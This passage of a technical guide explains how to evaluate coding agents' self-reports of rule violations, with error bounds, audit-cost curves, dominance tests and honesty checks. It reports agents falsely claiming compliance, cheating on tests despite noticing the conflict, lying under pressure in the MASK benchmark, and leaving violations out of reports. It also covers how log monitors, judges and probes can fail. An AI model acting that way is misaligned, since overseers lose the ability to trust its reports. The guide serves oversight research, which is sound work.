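An agent that raises one false alarm in 100 clean runs has an observed false-alarm rate of 1%, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 4.7%, which is too high. An agent with a true rate of 4.7% would raise at most one false alarm in 100 clean runs about 5% of the time.

The usual textbook formula adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, which gives an upper bound of only 2.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which give upper bounds of 4.4% and 4.6% here.

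If report B's false-alarm rate really is 1%, its chance of passing the test depends heavily on the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Most false alarms allowed | Chance that report B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 68% |
| 420 | 7 | 94% |

These figures treat the hit rate as known. If the agent admitted 50 of 100 violations, its true hit rate could be as low as 41%, and the limit on false alarms would then fall to 2.6%. The evaluator also needs more runs if many of them repeat the same task, because the agent's mistakes on repeated runs are not independent.

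### Use the violation rate from deployment

The evaluator can measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on a test set with many added violations, but has to estimate the prior from the work the overseer will see. If violations fall from 20% of runs to 1%, an admission from A (hit rate 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.10) is correct only about 7% of the time, and one from B about 34%.

B is then the better choice for an overseer with c = 0.08. It is worth 0.004, while A is worth nothing because even an admission from A no longer justifies an audit. An evaluator who published only the share of admissions that were true would mislead every overseer with a different violation rate. If the evaluator publishes the hit and false-alarm rates, each overseer can redo the calculation with their own violation rate.

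### 3. Turn text into categories

Overseers usually read a paragraph-long summary rather than a label. To value these summaries, an evaluator has to know how often each one occurs in each state, but almost none occurs twice. If 1,000 runs have 1,000 different summaries, each summary occurs with exactly one state. Someone who memorized which state went with each summary could identify the state of every run, so the summaries would seem to have the full value of 0.064 even if they were random words.

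Grouping similar texts helps only if the groups are large enough. If the summaries are pure noise and the evaluator sorts them into 500 pairs, about 64% of the pairs will contain two clean runs. The best rule for these data is to release those pairs and audit the rest, which gives a loss of 0.029 per run at c = 0.08 and an apparent value of 0.051. On new runs, the same rule releases 64% of the work, but a fifth of the released work contains violations, so the loss is 0.157 per run, almost twice the loss with no report.

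Guo, Ustun and Hullman used an algorithm that guards against this when they valued explanations. For self-reports, the report takes the place of the explanation and the log takes the place of the model's input:

1. Split the runs at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Sort the reports into clusters of similar texts. Try different numbers of clusters, such as 10, 20 and so on up to 200.
3. Sort the logs into smaller clusters inside each report cluster. This nesting ensures that the log is never less informative than the report.
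4. In the training set, count how often each state occurs in each log cluster and find the best action for it.
5. Apply those actions to both sets. Discard the clustering unless its performance on the training set is less than 0.01 above its performance on the test set.
6. Of the clusterings that remain, keep the one that performs best overall.

An evaluator can then value the report alone by applying steps 4 and 5 to the report clusters.

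The limit of 0.01 suits a task scored by accuracy, but it is too loose for the audit problem, where report A's entire value at c = 0.08 is 0.021. The winning score is somewhat too high because the algorithm picks the best of many clusterings on the same data. The evaluator should reserve a third set of runs for the published figure. Apart from sampling error, that figure is a minimum for the report's value, since clustering garbles the report and a careful reader of the full text might learn more.

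A fixed list of categories is simpler and easier to explain, but results can depend heavily on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between them. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 31B disclosed 9 of 20 violations as violations and described 7 more without calling them violations. Its hit rate is 45% if only the disclosures count as admissions and 80% if the descriptions count too. Because merging categories can only lose information, it is better to publish results for all five categories and let overseers merge them.

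### 4. Plot value against the audit cost

The main result should be a graph of each report's value at every audit cost (the Murphy diagram with value on the vertical axis), with a band showing the uncertainty. The evaluator can draw the band with the bootstrap, by resampling the tasks many times, redrawing the curve each time and shading the middle 95% of the curves. Resampling whole tasks keeps related runs together. But Bowyer and colleagues find that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few cases. For yes-or-no reports on independent runs, the evaluator can instead sample hit and false-alarm rates from their Bayesian posterior distributions and plot the curve for each pair.

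Checking whether one report is better than another at every threshold requires a test that covers all thresholds at once, such as the one Ehm and Krüger (2017) propose in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*. A band drawn separately at each threshold can't settle this. Their test starts from the hypothesis that forecast 1 dominates forecast 2. For each case, they calculate the difference in loss at every threshold. They add up these differences over all cases and measure the total area where forecast 1 does worse. Then they toss a coin for each case to decide whether to reverse the sign of its differences, and measure the area again. After repeating this 1,000 times, they reject the hypothesis if the real area is larger than almost all the randomized ones.

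Ehm and Krüger applied the test to the 186 quarters of US recession forecasts that Ehm and colleagues had studied. It rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominates the survey of forecasters (p = 0.010 or 0.002, depending on how they measured the area), but gave no evidence against the hypothesis that the survey dominates the model (p = 0.99). The test did well in simulations, although its validity depends partly on a mathematical inequality that they conjectured but could not prove.

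A p-value of 0.99 doesn't prove that the survey dominates. A test may fail to reject a hypothesis because the hypothesis is true or because there is too little data. With ten runs per agent, an evaluator would probably fail to reject either "A dominates B" or "B dominates A", though both are false.

Davidson and Duclos (2006), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, therefore turn the question around for comparisons of income distributions. Their starting hypothesis is that there is no dominance, so rejecting it leaves dominance as the only possibility. An evaluator can use the same logic for reports:

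1. Choose a range of audit costs before looking at the results.
2. At each cost in the range, divide the first report's lead in value by its standard error.
3. Find the smallest of these ratios.
4. Conclude that the first report is better throughout the range if even the smallest ratio is above 1.645.

The first report has to pass at every audit cost, so checking many costs doesn't make a false conclusion more likely, but the test needs a lot of data. It also can't cover all costs from 0 to 1. Davidson and Duclos show that nobody can establish dominance all the way into the tails of two continuous distributions, and a similar problem arises here because both reports become worthless at extreme audit costs. Report A is strictly better than its filtered copy only between c = 0.053 and c = 0.667, so an evaluator might test the range from 0.1 to 0.6. Davidson and Duclos also find that a suitable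 bootstrap can make such tests much more reliable than the standard large-sample formula does.

### 5. Measure what the report adds

An overseer who already has a log and a monitor needs to know how much the report adds. Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate this with two prediction models. One predicts the state from what the decision maker already has, and the other also uses the new signal. For each case, the evaluator finds the best action according to each model, then compares the average results of the two sets of actions. The evaluator must test both models on new data and make sure their probabilities are calibrated, because the method treats those probabilities as the beliefs of an ideal reader.

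The first model must make good use of the log, so the evaluator should use the strongest log monitor available. If the first model reads the log badly, the agent's summary will improve the second model's results, and the report will get credit for facts that were already in the log.

An experiment by EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, shows how a report can get credit for information it doesn't contain. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same apology and claim not to know the answer, so the replies themselves gave no way to tell the false denials from the true ones. Three judge models still told them apart with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. This was apparently because models tend to know the same things,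 so a question that the judge could answer was probably one that Gemma could answer too.

An evaluator can check whether the measured value comes from the reports by replacing every report with the same sentence and rerunning the whole analysis. Any value that remains comes from the task, the log or the judge.

### 6. Score the report at face value and after conversion

Some overseers believe what they read, while others keep a table that converts each report into the probability of a violation. The evaluator should calculate the report's value for both. For a yes-or-no report, a trusting overseer audits after "violation" and releases after "no violation". If the report states a probability, the trusting overseer compares it with c.

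| | Face value, c = 0.08 | Converted, c = 0.08 | Face value, c = 0.8 | Converted, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.021 | 0.021 | −0.032 | 0 |
| Report B | −0.029 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The gap between the two figures is how much the overseer loses by believing the report. At c = 0.08, an overseer who trusts report B's "no violation" releases work with an 11.2% risk of a violation and does worse than one with no report. At c = 0.8, trusting report A's admissions leads to audits that aren't worth doing.

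Both figures are necessary because an agent that always reports the opposite of the truth would look perfect by converted value alone, and an informative but overconfident agent could look useless by face value alone. The evaluator has to build the table on one set of runs and test it on another, or the gap will look larger than it is.

### 7. Test honesty separately

None of these figures measures honesty. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that execution records establish what happened, but not necessarily what the agent judged to be true when it wrote its report.

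The MASK benchmark offers a way to measure belief. Each example has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, and the right answer. It also has a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie and neutral prompts that ask for the same fact. Ren and colleagues asked the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, added two indirect questions. A language model converted each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compared the values. An answer that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie only if that belief was consistent across the other questions. They scored accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the right answer.

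For a coding agent, the proposition could be "this run changed a file that was off limits". To apply pressure, the evaluator could warn the agent that the user rejects any work with a violation. For the neutral question, the evaluator could give the log to the same model in a new session and ask what happened. The answer shows what the model concludes from the log, which may differ from what the agent believed during the run.

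The evaluator should publish the shares of honest, evasive and lying answers separately. MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by being vague or by having few consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and was explicitly honest in 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, lied in 26.6% and was explicitly honest in 47.6%. Llama therefore gets the higher honesty score, even though it lied in almost half of the examples where it was either honest or lying, compared with 36% for Claude.

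Testing each example once also understates the chance that an agent doing the same job many times will lie at least once. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in 42.1% of examples. The automatic labels also contain errors. They agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples checked by hand.

A test based on beliefs can classify a statement as a lie even when the model has warned its reader that the statement is false. In EleutherAI's example, a model announces that it is about to give a deceptive answer and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The claim about Ankara contradicts the model's belief, but the reader has been warned. Such a test can also miss deception. MASK covers false statements but not omissions, so it would not catch an agent that misleads an overseer by leaving a violation out of its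 report.

An agent's visible reasoning gives more direct evidence of what it believed during the run. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on tests. In 97% of them, two judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had noticed that the test contradicted the specification. The agents that failed to disclose the problem were therefore rarely unaware of it.

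Reading belief from a model's internal activity is riskier. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each probe gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one dataset.

### 8. Repeat the tests after each change

A developer can unintentionally change an agent's reporting habits by updating the model, rewording its instructions or giving it a new report form. Results for a closely related model are no substitute for testing the agent itself. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, while Gemma 4 31B did so after 4 of 20.

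A sudden change in the share of runs with an admission is a good reason to investigate, but a steady share is little evidence that the report is as accurate as before. Repeating the tests only when the share changes can therefore miss a decline. With Report A, 24% of runs have an admission. A new version with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.175 would produce the same share, but the risk of a violation after a report of "no violation" would rise from 5.3% to 13%. An overseer with c = 0.08 who kept releasing those runs would lose more than by auditing every run.

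The evaluator therefore has to measure both rates again, using some new tasks in case the developer has trained on the old ones. If a language model judge labels the runs, the evaluator also has to recheck its error rates, because they may differ for the new version of the agent. The evaluator should report the exact versions of the agent, its instructions and the judge with the published results.

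### A sample results table

These hypothetical results show what an evaluator might publish about reports A and B after testing each agent on 200 runs with a violation and 500 clean runs. The brackets show 95% ranges, and the values assume that violations occur in 20% of runs. The overseer's log monitor has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.075, and its mistakes are independent of the agents'.

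| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% (74 to 85%) | 50% (43 to 57%) |
| False-alarm rate | 10% (7.7 to 12.9%) | 1% (0.4 to 2.3%) |
| Probability of a violation after "violation", if 20% of runs have one | 67% | 93% |
| The same, if 1% of runs have one | 7% | 34% |
| Value at c = 0.08 | 0.021 (0.009 to 0.030) | 0 |
| Value at c = 0.5 | 0.040 (0.027 to 0.051) | 0.046 (0.037 to 0.053) |
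| Value at c = 0.8 | 0 | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.018) |
| Cost of believing the report at c = 0.08 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Cost of believing the report at c = 0.8 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Added value over the log monitor at c = 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Added value over the log monitor at c = 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Unreported violations that the agent admits when asked neutrally | 4 of 40 | 70 of 100 |

An overseer whose violation rate is far from 20% should first recalculate the values from the hit and false-alarm rates. Otherwise, they can use the row nearest their own audit cost. At c = 0.08, report A is clearly better. At c = 0.5, report B leads by 0.006, but the 95% range for that lead runs from −0.008 to 0.021, so the test doesn't establish which is better.

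At c = 0.8, only report B is useful without the monitor. Adding the monitor makes the two reports equally valuable, because the probability of a violation rises to 94% when report A contains an admission that the monitor confirms. At c = 0.08, the monitor makes report B useful as well, because runs that both B and the monitor clear have a risk of only 5.2%, which is low enough to release them.

The last row concerns honesty. The agent behind report A seems not to have noticed most of the violations it didn't report, whereas the agent behind report B apparently knew about 70 of the 100 it didn't report. An overseer with c = 0.8 and no monitor would still gain more from the second agent, even though it is less honest. They might gain even more by asking it the neutral question after every run, which could raise its hit rate to 85%. But the neutral question is a new report channel, so the evaluator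 would first have to measure how often the agent answers "yes" after a clean run.
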